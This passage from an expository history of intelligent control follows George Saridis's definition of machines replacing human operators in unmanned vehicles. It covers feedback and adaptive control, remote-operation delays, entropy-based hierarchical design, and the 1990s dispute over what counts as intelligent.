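# Intelligent control as a replacement for human decision-making in unmanned vehicles: the definition and its limits

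## Control, operators and unmanned vehicles: the basic ideas

Intelligent control is the branch of control engineering that builds machines to do the planning, deciding and learning that a human operator would otherwise do. Much of the work concerns unmanned vehicles: aircraft, spacecraft, ships, submarines and cars with nobody on board at the controls. The operator is the person who steers, commands or supervises such a vehicle, and engineers have had to decide when a machine should take that person's place. This history follows the answer given by the control engineer George Saridis, that a machine should do so where the environment "doesn't allow or doesn't justify the presence of a human operator", as reproduced in *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems* (2015).

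Whether an environment allows an operator depends on distance, delay and danger, and one can often calculate it. Deciding whether the environment justifies an operator requires different evidence, because that is a judgement about cost and about what people are willing to leave to a machine.

### Feedback, adaptation and learning

Engineers call the system under control the plant. For a small drone that has to hover at 50 metres, the plant is the airframe, its motors and the way they respond in the air. Wilson, Marchetti and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Control*, write a plant in the usual form:

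x' = f(x, u), y = h(x)

Here x is the state of the drone (its height and vertical speed), u is the input (the total thrust of the rotors), and x' is the rate at which the state changes. The function f describes the physics that determines this rate from the current state and thrust. The output y is the quantity of interest, here the height.

The simplest controller is open-loop. If the drone weighs 20 newtons, the designer calculates that 20 newtons of thrust will balance the weight, and the controller applies that thrust without measuring the result. This works as long as the model is exact and nothing disturbs the drone. If a downdraught pushes the drone five metres lower, it stays there, because the thrust doesn't depend on height.

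Feedback control repairs this by measuring the output and comparing it with the desired output, y_d:

e = y_d − y, u = g(e)

The error e is how far the drone is below its 50-metre target, and the control law g turns that error into thrust. One possible law is u = 20 + 5e newtons, plus a damping term that depends on how fast e is changing. Without damping, the drone would bob up and down around the target. If a downdraught pushes the drone down to 48 metres, the error is 2 and the 5e term adds 10 newtons, so the drone climbs even if the designer did not foresee the downdraught. The extra thrust fades as the drone nears its target.

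Now let the drone pick up a parcel that weighs 5 newtons. The plant itself has changed, which Wilson and colleagues express by adding time-varying parameters: x' = f(x, u, A(t)). Under the old law the drone settles where 5e = 5, one metre too low. An engineer could cure that particular error with a fixed term that adds up e over time, but the heavier drone would still respond more sluggishly than intended. An adaptive controller changes its own numbers while it flies:

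u = g(e, K)

K is a set of variable parameters. In the drone, these are the hovering thrust and the gain, the number that multiplies the error. With the parcel on board, the hovering thrust should increase from 20 to 25 newtons, and the gain from 5 to 6.25 to keep the response as quick as before. The controller can reach these values indirectly, by estimating the new weight and recalculating, or directly, by adjusting K until the drone behaves as it should.

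When the drone sets the parcel down, the adaptive controller gradually returns to the old values, and with the next parcel it repeats the whole search. The encyclopedia article *Intelligent Control* (Antsaklis, 1997) distinguishes learning control from adaptive control by its use of memory. A learning controller must store past cases so that it can use them when a similar situation returns, whereas an adaptive algorithm does not retain the circumstances in which a set of values worked. A learning drone would store the pair (25, 6.25) with some sign of the situation, such as a closed gripper, and apply it at once the next time.

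A controller might learn parameters, but Antsaklis also lists the plant, the environment, and new goals and constraints. Learning can happen offline, before the vehicle enters service, or online, during operation. A controller that learned in a simulator and no longer changes in flight is a frozen controller. Engineers disagree about whether it should be called intelligent.

### What an operator does besides steering

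All these equations take y_d as given. Somebody decided that the drone should be at 50 metres, and had a reason.

*Toward Intelligent Flight Control* (Stengel, 1993) divides a pilot's work into sensing, regulation and decision making. Sensing and regulation are fast and leave little time for thought, while decision making is slower and takes concentration. The feedback law above takes over regulation, and Stengel judged that computers could already match human pilots at this work about as closely as mathematical models could predict it. Researchers had given much less attention to modeling pilots' decisions. An autopilot that holds a heading therefore takes over manual control for a while but leaves most of the job to the pilot.

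An operator using the drone to inspect a bridge chooses the goal, and she may change it when she notices a crack she was not asked to look for. She plans the order in which to visit the piers so that the battery lasts. If the altimeter shows a steady 50 metres while the camera shows the deck coming closer, she concludes that the altimeter has failed. The feedback law uses only the measured error, so it would continue to rely on the false reading. After a few flights she knows that the wind curls around the third pier, and she approaches it from the other side. She also decides when to give up, because a crowd has gathered underneath or because the pictures are not worth the risk.

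Planning is harder to specify for a machine than it looks. Antsaklis gives the example of an instruction to repair a satellite. The top level of the control system has to decide whether the repair is possible in the system's present condition and which robot should do it. It then issues subtasks: go to the satellite, open the hatch, repair. A middle level breaks "go to the satellite" into legs of a path, including a detour around an obstacle, and conventional control laws at the lowest level carry out each leg. The kind of feedback that holds the drone at 50 metres belongs to this lowest level.

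The "operator" in the definition of intelligent control can be a large group of people, as in some cases of fault diagnosis. Antsaklis notes that when something went wrong on the space shuttle, a large number of engineers in Houston worked on the problem and then sent detailed instructions to the crew. He uses the case as a lesson in humility, because a vehicle on a very long journey would have to carry the expertise of all those engineers on board.

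Decisions to stop, or to act on little evidence, raise a different kind of problem. People sometimes gamble when they lack firm knowledge of a situation. Stengel asked whether an intelligent machine should be allowed to do the same, and which decisions it could make without human supervision. Control laws do not provide the answers, which he thought depended on the application and the mission.

### Remote, supervised and unattended operation

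A person may still steer a vehicle that has nobody on board. In remote piloting, the operator sees through the vehicle's sensors and works its controls in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, classifies real-time braking, steering and acceleration by a remote driver as remote driving, not as driving automation.

This affects how one reads Saridis's first condition, because danger can keep people out of a place without preventing them from controlling what happens there. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, Sheridan traces modern remote manipulators to mechanical arms from around 1945, which let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. The operator still made every decision. A hazardous environment is therefore a reason to hand decisions to a machine only if something also hinders control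 from outside.

In supervisory control, the human sets goals, monitors and may intervene, while the machine carries out the task. Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders, and gets back reports of progress and difficulties. The machine works from these instructions and its own sensing. For supervision to be real, the operator must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have some means of doing so, such as a communication link. The International Committee of the Red Cross sets out these conditions in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*.

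Some driverless vehicles reverse the arrangement, and the machine calls the person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's remote staff do not watch its cars continuously. They answer requests from a car, and its driving system may use or reject their advice. The truck company Aurora told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that if nobody answers, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. These are the companies' descriptions of their own designs.

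In unattended operation, no one can intervene, at least for a time. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020), in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles*, describe underwater vehicles that can exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission. An unattended vehicle is not necessarily intelligent. A submarine that follows a stored track and surfaces at the end is automatic because it only executes commands. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues distinguish such a vehicle from an autonomous one, which recognises different circumstances and selects among possible actions. Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have drawn up several scales for it. One vehicle may pass through all three kinds of operation in a single mission.

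### When an operator can act in time

Delay decides many of these cases. Suppose a hazard appears and the vehicle has T seconds before harm occurs. The picture takes d₁ seconds to reach the operator, she takes r seconds to decide, and her command takes d₂ seconds to travel back. She can prevent the harm only if

d₁ + r + d₂ < T

and the vehicle must still be able to brake or turn in what remains.

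Delay also degrades feedback that passes through a remote operator. The drone's pilot responds to an error that is already out of date. She sees 48 metres when the drone has reached 50 and is still rising, so she keeps adding thrust. Then she sees the overshoot late and cuts the thrust for too long. Sheridan describes the usual move-and-wait workaround, in which the operator makes a small move, stops until the result comes back, and then makes the next one. This works, slowly, for a robot arm that can stand still, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Supervisory control removes the problem by running the fast loop on the vehicle, so that only goals and reports cross the distance.

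Mars is the clearest case of a delay too long for remote driving. A radio signal travelling at about 300,000 kilometres a second takes 12.5 minutes to cover 225 million kilometres. The distance changes as the planets move, and NASA gives a range of 4 to 22 minutes. If a driver on Earth saw a rock in the rover's path, the image would already be 12.5 minutes old, and her order to stop would arrive 25 minutes after the camera took it. A rover moving at only two metres a minute would have gone 50 metres by then. Driving with a joystick is therefore impossible, as NASA says of its Perseverance rover, which avoids rocks and other hazards by itself. Specialists on Earth still work out its route and plan its activities, because the delay leaves plenty of time for planning.

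Under water, distances are short but signals are slow. Radio hardly penetrates sea water, so submarines communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A command to a submarine 3 kilometres away takes 2 seconds, and exchanging a report and an order takes 4, during which a vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second moves 8 metres. This delay would be tolerable in open water, but not close to a wreck or a wall of ice. Low bandwidth is a larger obstacle, and MahmoudZadeh and colleagues name it as a restriction on these vehicles. They also report that most operators still keep close control, which is expensive and in some situations infeasible. Both of Saridis's conditions therefore apply to underwater vehicles. Unexpected events can also lead to the loss of the vehicle, as with Autosub2, a research submarine that disappeared under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica.

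The third calculation concerns a remotely driven car travelling at 15 metres a second, about 54 kilometres an hour. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the car travels 3.75 metres before a signal arrives. If the picture and the command each take that long, it travels 7.5 metres, plus the distance covered during the driver's own reaction time. Waymo reports similar delays, with a one-way median of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, although its staff there give advice and do not drive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also reports that Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, a speed at which the car travels 1.1 metres in a quarter of a second. Delay therefore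 puts a remote driver at a disadvantage compared with one in the car, but driving more slowly removes much of that disadvantage.

Drones that meet other aircraft fall somewhere between the rover and the car. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, assume a round-trip delay of between 0.2 and 10 seconds. Their software calculates in advance, for each combination of relative position, speed and heading, how long the drone can safely wait for its pilot before the onboard system must act. In 10,000 simulated encounters the waiting caused no near mid-air collision, and the drone made about 16 per cent more use of the pilot's commands than it did with the onboard system alone. The result depends on a preset model of how the other aircraft might move. By contrast, the National Academies explain that closing speeds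 and communication delays meant collision avoidance on the US Navy's Triton drones had to be automated and on board, with the pilot learning of the manoeuvre as soon as possible afterwards.

Companies could put a person in every driverless taxi, or at a remote wheel for each one, so the question for cars is whether human control is worth paying for. Waymo says it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That ratio shows how many salaries the company saves. It is harder to tell how much deciding the 70 people still do, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in.

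There can also be reasons other than cost to replace an operator. Antsaklis mentions faster response, relief from mundane tasks and protection from hazards. For aircraft, Stengel considered intelligent control justified only if it materially improves what the aircraft can do, saves time or money on the mission, or makes the system safer and more reliable. One can measure each of these, but one may improve while another gets worse, and a vehicle that is cheaper without its operator may not be safer.

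## How the definition arose, 1971–1989

The term "intelligent control" is older than Saridis's definition of it. In 1971 K. S. Fu, an engineer who worked on pattern recognition and learning machines, published an article whose title described the subject as "an intersection of artificial intelligence and automatic control". Wilson and colleagues credit Fu with coining the term, and Evans and Messina, in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, trace the field to Fu and Saridis. Meystel and Messina (2000), in *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems*, date the term to the late 1970s and credit the two men jointly, but Fu's title shows he was using it several years earlier.

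### From two fields to three

In 1971, control engineers had a strong theory of feedback for systems they could describe with equations. Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on other parts of an operator's job, such as recognising objects and searching for plans, and seldom had to keep a moving machine stable. Fu wanted one system to do both kinds of work. According to *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems*, he associated intelligent control with decision making, image recognition, adaptation to uncertain surroundings, self-organisation and planning, which control theorists had traditionally left out. For a drone that inspects a bridge, Fu's list would include recognising a crack in the picture or choosing the next pier, but not holding a height of 50 metres.

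Saridis took up the term "intelligent control" when engineers were using "adaptive" and "learning" for overlapping ideas, in what Wilson and colleagues call a "terminology war". One proposal was to group both under self-organising control, meaning any system with features beyond those of stochastic control, which deals with random disturbances whose statistics the designer knows. In *Toward the realization of intelligent controls* (1979), Saridis ranked control methods by sophistication, from classical through optimal and stochastic control to the adaptive and learning kinds. He predicted that intelligent control would come next, as a discipline capable of high-level decision making and of carrying out whole tasks. He described the paper as an account of his past experience, current research and hopes for the field.

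He offered an artificial limb as a case study to show that the idea was feasible. Two years earlier, he and Harry Stephanou had published a hierarchical control scheme for a prosthetic arm. The operator of such an arm is its wearer, who is never kept away by distance or danger. Intelligent control presumably lets the wearer ask for a movement without having to work each joint. The first demonstration was therefore about sparing a person detailed work, and did not involve the absent operator of the later definition.

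Saridis added operations research to Fu's two fields. Operations research is the mathematical study of how to allocate resources and choose among plans, and it gave him a way to treat deciding well as a calculation. In *On The Theory Of Intelligent Controls*, Saridis and Valavanis (1988) formulated the whole problem as mathematical programming, a technique that searches for the choice that minimizes some quantity within given limits. By then the three-field view was standard. Participants at the first symposium on intelligent control, in 1985, had defined their subject as the intersection of control theory, artificial intelligence and operations research. According to *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems*, specialists in each field were reluctant to go far into the others. Control theorists avoided psychology and cognitive science, while artificial intelligence researchers avoided the mathematics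 of dynamic systems.

### Three functions and two conditions

Saridis defined intelligent control as control that "would replace a human mind in making decisions, planning control strategies", "learning new functions by training" and performing other, unspecified intelligent functions. It would do so whenever the environment rules out a human operator or does not justify one. Meystel and Messina quote this wording, but the copy of their paper posted online in 2015 lacks the reference numbers, so the date of Saridis's sentence is uncertain. It may come from his 1977 book on self-organising control, the 1979 article or one of his 1980s papers.

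Making a decision means choosing among actions available now, while planning means working out a sequence of actions before starting on it. Learning by training means acquiring a function that the designer did not build in, as when the bridge inspector discovers that the wind curls around the third pier. Saridis also expected such systems to identify objects and to respond to "fuzzy or qualitative comments", so a person could tell the machine to stay well clear of the deck without giving a distance.

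This wording does not cover the choice of goals. Meystel and Messina noticed the gap and explained that control generally means driving a process towards a goal that someone has specified in advance. On that reading, Saridis's definition transfers less to the machine than the phrase "replace a human mind" suggests, because the machine works out how to inspect the bridge but a person still decides that it should be inspected.

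The first condition, that the environment does not allow an operator, can stop being true. A stronger pressure hull may let a person in, or a better communication link may let her take control from outside. In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, a paper from the early 1990s, Saridis called unmanned space exploration the most important application for his own group, because at such distances people can exchange only general commands and reports with the machine. He also mentioned sentries inside nuclear containment buildings, and material handling, assembly and inspection in automated factories. People do that factory work every day, so only the second condition can cover it.

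Whether an operator's presence is justified depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose a survey company loses an underwater vehicle on 1 per cent of missions without an operator and on 0.5 per cent with one. The vehicle costs £200,000 and the operator £3,000 a mission. Her presence saves, on average, 0.005 × £200,000 = £1,000 a mission, so the company cannot justify paying her. If each lost vehicle also does £600,000 of damage to somebody else's pipeline, her presence saves 0.005 × £800,000 = £4,000 a mission, which is more than she costs. But the company has little reason to count the pipeline owner's losses unless someone makes it pay for them.

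Saridis did not say who should make this judgement. The company, the pipeline owner, an insurer and a regulator could each reach a different answer, and his definition gives no reason to prefer any of them. He also joined the conditions with "or", so an unfavourable balance of costs is sufficient by itself, even where a person could easily do the work.

Both conditions concern the human and her surroundings, and neither requires the machine to be good at the job. An environment may exclude people and also be too difficult for every available controller, in which case it may be sensible to send no vehicle at all. The definition identifies where replacing the operator would be useful, but an engineer still has to show that a particular machine can do the operator's job.

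Saridis's later papers describe a less complete replacement. Saridis and Valavanis (1988), in *Analytical design of intelligent machines*, wrote of machines that work in uncertain environments with minimum supervision by, or interaction with, a human operator. This wording allows some human involvement, and the design Saridis developed over these years had a natural place for a person.

### The three levels of Saridis's machine

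Saridis divided an intelligent machine into an organization level, which plans the task, a coordination level, which assigns the parts of the task, and an execution level, which carries them out. He kept these three levels from 1979 onwards but changed what they contained. *Architectures for Intelligent Machines* describes a version for a robot that builds structures in space and might, for example, be commanded to pick up a strut.

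The organization level first translates the command into machine code and identifies which of its abilities the task might involve. Its long-term memory holds m primitive events, such as moving the arm or locating an object, and l abstract actions that link these events. Each of these n = m + l items is a node in a Boltzmann machine, a neural network whose units switch on and off with probabilities that depend on the strength of their connections. A variable xᵢ equals 1 if item i is part of the task and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that xᵢ = 1. The organization level discards items whose probability is too low for the command.

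The network then joins the remaining items into strings, such as "locate the strut, plan a path, move the arm, grasp". Researchers had first proposed this kind of network for generating text, where it would combine letters into words and words into sentences. Saridis used it to combine events into tasks. The level calculates an entropy for each string, selects the string with the lowest, and keeps the string with the next-lowest entropy as a backup plan. It learns by raising or lowering the probabilities and connection weights after the job, according to the result. The plan contains no coordinates and hardly depends on where the strut is.

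The coordination level fits the plan to the actual surroundings. A dispatcher reads the string and assigns work to coordinators for vision, motion, planning and grasping. It requests a model of the scene, including the strut's position, from the vision coordinator, and the planning coordinator uses this model to set the arm's path. The dispatcher passes the path's end points and the performance standard to the motion coordinator, and prepares the force and proximity sensors for the grasp. The vision coordinator then switches to monitoring. Saridis modelled the dispatcher and the coordinators with Petri nets, which show which steps must finish before another can start.

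The execution level consists of the cameras, motors and grippers, along with the feedback laws that run them. One coordinator controls each group of hardware. In the laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where Saridis directed a centre for space robotics, this level included two robot arms, a laser rangefinder, two cameras on the ceiling and two on the wrist of one arm. The coordinators receive reports from the hardware during the task, and the organization level updates its long-term memory afterwards.

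Saridis also considered where to put each part. If a local dispatcher and the coordinators are beside the hardware, the bulky sensor data can stay on site and only short messages travel to a remote station. His example was robots that work in space, with task planning and monitoring on Earth. In terms of his definition, the environment prevents the operator from working in orbit but not from planning on the ground. The two conditions may therefore hold for one function and fail for another, so one has to apply them separately to deciding, planning and learning.

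### Entropy as a common measure

A planner, a dispatcher and a motor controller do such different things that engineers normally judge them by different standards. Saridis wanted a single quantity that he could add up over the whole machine. Saridis and Valavanis (1985), in *Information Theoretic Approach for Knowledge Engineering and Intelligent Machines*, set out the need for a measure that would connect the intelligence of the higher levels with the precision of the lower ones. The quantity they settled on was entropy, which in information theory measures the uncertainty of a choice. For k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1, it is

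H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

in units of bits.

Suppose an underwater survey vehicle has three possible routes, and its planner gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the best. The three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, so H = 1.157 bits. With no information about the routes, the planner would give each a probability of one third, and H would be log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the maximum for three options. If it gave one route a probability of 1, H would be 0. The information that changed the probabilities from equal to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has removed 0.428 bits of uncertainty.

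At the execution level the controller has a continuous range of thrusts to choose from, and engineers usually judge it by cost. Saridis (1984), in *Control performance as an entropy*, connected the two ideas. Let u be a control law and let V(u) be its expected cost over the whole manoeuvre, for instance the energy it uses plus a penalty for straying from the path. The designer treats the choice of u as uncertain and gives each candidate a probability density

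p(u) = exp(−λ − μV(u))

where μ is a positive constant that determines how strongly cost counts and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This form comes from a principle due to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which tells the designer to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. Cheap control laws receive high probabilities and expensive ones low probabilities. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the entropy is then

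H = λ + μ × (average of V)

For fixed constants, a lower average cost means a lower entropy, so the control law that is best in the ordinary sense also minimises entropy.

To apply the formula to the three routes, suppose the second takes 1.25 kilowatt-hours more than the first and the third takes 1.95 more. If the cost in the formula is this extra energy and μ = 1, then λ = 0.357 gives the same probabilities as before, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average extra energy is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.445 kilowatt-hours. The planner's uncertainty is λ plus this average, so H = 0.357 + 0.445 = 0.802 in natural units, or 1.157 bits.

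On this basis Saridis gave a second definition of intelligent control, which *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems* also reproduces, as the mathematical problem of finding the sequence of decisions and controls that minimizes the total entropy of a machine with this layered structure. This definition no longer includes the human operator, so an engineer can solve the problem without asking whether her presence is possible or justified.

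Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and does not depend on what the options are. Suppose the vehicle's first route runs through an abandoned fishing net and the third through open water, and the entropy is 1.157 bits. If the planner swaps the probabilities of these two routes, so that open water becomes the more likely choice, the entropy stays the same. A planner working from an outdated chart might give the route through the net a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy would fall to 0.16 bits, but the vehicle would be more likely to get caught.

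The energy version has the same weakness, because V includes only the factors the designer put into it. If she counted kilowatt-hours and left out nets, the route that uses the least energy will have the highest probability, however dangerous it is. She could add a term for danger, but she would first have to know where the nets are and how many kilowatt-hours a lost vehicle is worth.

A further difficulty is that the formula Saridis used for vision systems ignores the average time a program takes. If a camera program's running time follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²). A program that takes about 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, has an entropy of −0.88 in natural units, while one that takes about 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second, has an entropy of 1.42. The slow program is better by this measure because its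 running time is more predictable. A sonar that always reads two metres too deep would also score well, since a constant error adds no spread.

Saridis had to guard against a related problem in the organization level. The quantity −p log p is near zero when p is close to 1 and also when p is close to 0, so a hopeless connection between two events can score as well as a nearly certain one. He put a lower limit on the probabilities, with the aim that the minimum should correspond to the most likely sequence. He was also explicit that learning can reduce only part of the uncertainty. In the coordination level he wrote

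H(M) = H(E) + H(T|E)

where H(M) is the total uncertainty, H(E) is the uncertainty of the environment, and H(T|E) is the uncertainty that remains, once the environment is known, about how to translate a command into action. Experience reduces H(T|E). The currents and the nets belong to H(E), and no amount of practice at translating commands will remove them.

### Why precision rises as intelligence falls

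The three levels follow what Saridis called the principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence. The organization level does the most reasoning and works with the least detail. The execution level does hardly any reasoning but has to position a gripper exactly. Saridis saw the same pattern in human organizations, where a director decides from a few figures and a clerk handles thousands.

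Saridis (1989), in *Analytic formulation of the principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence*, went beyond the analogy with office life by deriving the principle from a probabilistic model and expressing it in entropies. His argument starts from his definition of machine intelligence, which appears in the task force report *Defining Intelligent Control* (Antsaklis, 1993). Machine intelligence is the process of turning data into knowledge, and knowledge is structured information that removes uncertainty about a specific task. Applying intelligence to a database therefore produces a flow of knowledge. Saridis also assumed that, for what he called a passive task, this flow must be constant throughout the machine.

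These statements are enough to reconstruct the reasoning. Let D be the database that a level works with, I the machine intelligence it applies, and K the flow of knowledge that results. If D and I together determine K, and K in turn reveals both, the standard rule for joint entropies gives

H(K) = H(D) + H(I|D)

Here H(K) is the uncertainty of the flow of knowledge, H(D) is the part in the data, and H(I|D) is the part left for the level's own processing to account for once the data are given. Suppose H(K) is 10 bits at every level. An organization level with a small database, where H(D) is 2 bits, has an H(I|D) of 8 bits, while an execution level with a large database, where H(D) is 9 bits, has an H(I|D) of 1 bit. With H(K) fixed, H(I|D) falls as H(D) grows. Saridis equated database size with complexity and took precision to be proportional to complexity, so precision rises as intelligence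 falls.

The derivation depends heavily on the constant flow. A sonar processor that discards most of its echoes and passes on the word "obstacle" handles a lot of data and delivers little knowledge, and the algebra allows it to be badly designed as well. "Intelligence" here stands for an entropy term, so a high value does not mean that the level reasons well. The principle is better understood as a rule for laying out a machine than as a discovery about intelligence.

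The organization level handles little data and exchanges short messages, so it is the easiest of the three levels to leave to a person far away. The execution level needs fast and detailed feedback, which a remote operator is worst at providing. As a rule for layout, the principle therefore favours automating the work that needs the least intelligence and leaving the work that needs the most to a person, provided there is a working link. This fits poorly with defining intelligent control as a replacement for human decision-making. Antsaklis records that a human manager took the place of the organization level when the Rensselaer group tested its system on assembling a truss.

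### A simulated underwater vehicle

A few years after the 1989 paper, Lima and Saridis, also at Rensselaer, applied the same framework to a simulated underwater vehicle in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Applied to Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. The vehicle has a robot arm and a pair of cameras, and its task is to grasp a cable. It has a rough estimate of the cable's position, and it can either use the cameras to improve that estimate or reach for the cable without them. It has several control programs for each step, and the water is either clear or muddy.

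Earlier work in the group had used entropy to select the most reliable program for a job. Lima and Saridis objected that the most reliable program may take too much time, memory or processing power to be usable. They scored each option by

J = 1 − R + wC

where R is its reliability, the probability that it meets its specification, C is its cost in resources, and w is a weight that balances cost against reliability. The machine prefers the lowest J. It does not know the reliabilities in advance and estimates them from its successes and failures.

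Lima and Saridis assigned the values below for R and the weighted cost wC to the ways of locating the cable. The values of J follow from these by arithmetic if relying on the rough estimate has zero cost.

| Way of locating the cable | R in clear water | R in muddy water | wC | J in clear water | J in muddy water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, fewer viewpoints | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
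| Cameras, more viewpoints | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rough estimate only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In clear water, the cameras with fewer viewpoints have the best (lowest) score, although using more viewpoints would cut the failure rate from 15 per cent to 5. In muddy water, the rough estimate scores best, although it is the least reliable option. Both results depend on w. With a quarter of the weight on cost, the cameras with more viewpoints would be the best choice in both conditions, scoring 0.175 in clear water and 0.325 in muddy water, against 0.225 and 0.375 with fewer viewpoints. By setting w, the designer decides how much cost to accept for greater reliability, and Saridis's second condition requires the same kind of judgement about the operator.

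The simulated machine learned these preferences. Lima and Saridis changed the water from clear to muddy at step 400 without signalling the change, and averaged the results of 50 runs. The machine switched from the cameras to the rough estimate, as expected from the scores. It adapted less well in the grasp itself. The gripper had four settings for how it yields on contact. The reliability of the best setting in clear water fell from 0.95 to 0.80 in mud, while that of the worst rose from 0.80 to 0.95. When the plots end, some 400 steps after the change, the machine still did not choose the new best setting most often, although the probability of choosing it was slowly rising.

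The learning rule explains the delay. Lima and Saridis took it from a paper that Fu had published with Z. J. Nikolić in 1966, five years before he wrote about intelligent control. After N trials, the probability p of choosing the option that currently looks best changes to

p + (1 − p)/(N + 1)

The steps become smaller as N grows, which lets the machine settle on an answer. If an option has a probability near 0 after 400 trials and then becomes the best, its probability after k more trials is k/(400 + k). This reaches one half only when k = 400, so the machine needs about as many trials to reverse a preference as it took to form it.

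Lima and Saridis chose the reliabilities from physical considerations and used them to generate random successes and failures, so the experiment tests the learning method but gives little evidence of how well a real arm would grasp a real cable. Several hundred attempts are easy to simulate on a computer, but a battery-powered vehicle would be unlikely to manage that many in water that may clear again within the hour.

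## The dispute over what counts as intelligent, from 1990

Nineteen years after Fu's article, control engineers still did not agree on what "intelligent control" meant. In July 1990 some of them met to discuss it during a NATO study institute on expert systems and robotics in Corfu, Greece. According to Hamano's *Intelligent Control* (1991), a summary of the meeting, Saridis spoke on the definition and limitations of intelligent control, S. Tzafestas on the need for a clear definition, and G. Honderd on why industry needed such control. The summary cites only a paper by Jaynes and the 1988 article by Saridis and Valavanis, so Saridis probably presented the version of his definition in which a machine minimizes entropy. The title of Tzafestas's talk suggests that this version had not ended the disagreement.

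In May 1993 the IEEE Control Systems Society set up a task force to define "intelligent control". Its thirteen members, Saridis among them, argued by email all summer, met in Chicago in August and reported in December. Antsaklis, who chaired the group and drafted the report, complained that many people applied the term to any controller that used a neural network or fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth. Some of the definitions in the report would exclude some of these controllers.

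Under the report's joint definition, an intelligent system must adapt to significant unanticipated changes, which makes learning essential. It must do so largely by itself, and it must cope with complexity, usually through a hierarchy. No member objected to the report's main points, but the statements that members contributed individually contradict one another.

Two machines illustrate the disagreements. One is a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The other is a drone that has to photograph six bridge piers. It plans a route from a map and its battery charge, and replans if a headwind drains the battery too fast.

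### Behaviour or understanding

James Albus, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted a definition broad enough for insects, people and machines. In Antsaklis's report he defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. An action is appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. If the drone photographs all six piers on 90 per cent of flights when it starts upwind and 70 per cent when it starts downwind, starting upwind is the appropriate action.

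Albus added that designers, programmers and operators normally set a machine's goals and standard of success. He also thought that a system can be intelligent without learning, since many animals behave intelligently by instinct, and that it needs to learn only to become more intelligent. This conflicts with the joint definition, in which learning is essential, although Antsaklis softened the conflict by applying that definition to "highly" intelligent systems.

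Albus placed the thermostat at the bottom of his range of intelligence, and the drone belongs somewhere above it. His definition has no threshold, so almost any working feedback loop counts as intelligent to some degree. This suits a general theory of intelligence, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether a machine can take over from an operator.

Michael Lemmon, who worked with Antsaklis at the University of Notre Dame, objected to calling a controller intelligent because it copies the decisions of human operators. His example was a temperature control system that labels a certain range "TOO HOT". The designer chose the range, so the system depends on the designer's understanding of heat. Lemmon concluded that the designer is intelligent and the system is not. An intelligent system would have to work out for itself what its symbols stand for, a process he called symbol binding.

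The thermostat fails this test, and the drone may too. Suppose its map labels a square "CLEAR" if the square is at least three metres from any structure, a margin the designer chose for calm weather. In strong gusts three metres is too little, but the drone keeps planning routes through squares labelled "CLEAR". Lemmon warned of this kind of failure, in which the plant or its surroundings change and the controller keeps issuing commands that no longer make sense. A drone that measured how far the gusts pushed it and widened the margin to five metres would have done some symbol binding.

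Even this drone needs a standard for judging the new margin, such as avoiding collisions. Lemmon required the standard to be internal to the system. In practice, a designer usually supplies the standard too, so his objection can be raised again about the standard itself. The objection is more useful as a measure of degree, and Lemmon himself proposed the extent to which a system binds its own symbols as one way to quantify its intelligence.

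He also concluded that if intelligence is an internal property, watching a machine at work cannot always establish whether it has any. The drone with the fixed margin and the drone with the adjustable one fly the same route on a calm day, so an engineer has to disturb them, for instance with a large fan, to tell them apart. A long record of safe flights in ordinary weather is therefore weak evidence about what a machine will do when its categories no longer fit the conditions.

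### Four degrees, or none yet

Alex Meystel, of Drexel University, identified intelligence by the procedures a system uses. He named three: generalisation, which groups details into larger units; focusing attention, which selects a part to examine more closely; and combinatorial search, which tries out combinations. He believed every other property of intelligence, including learning, could be reduced to these. Together, they produce several levels of detail and save a great deal of computation.

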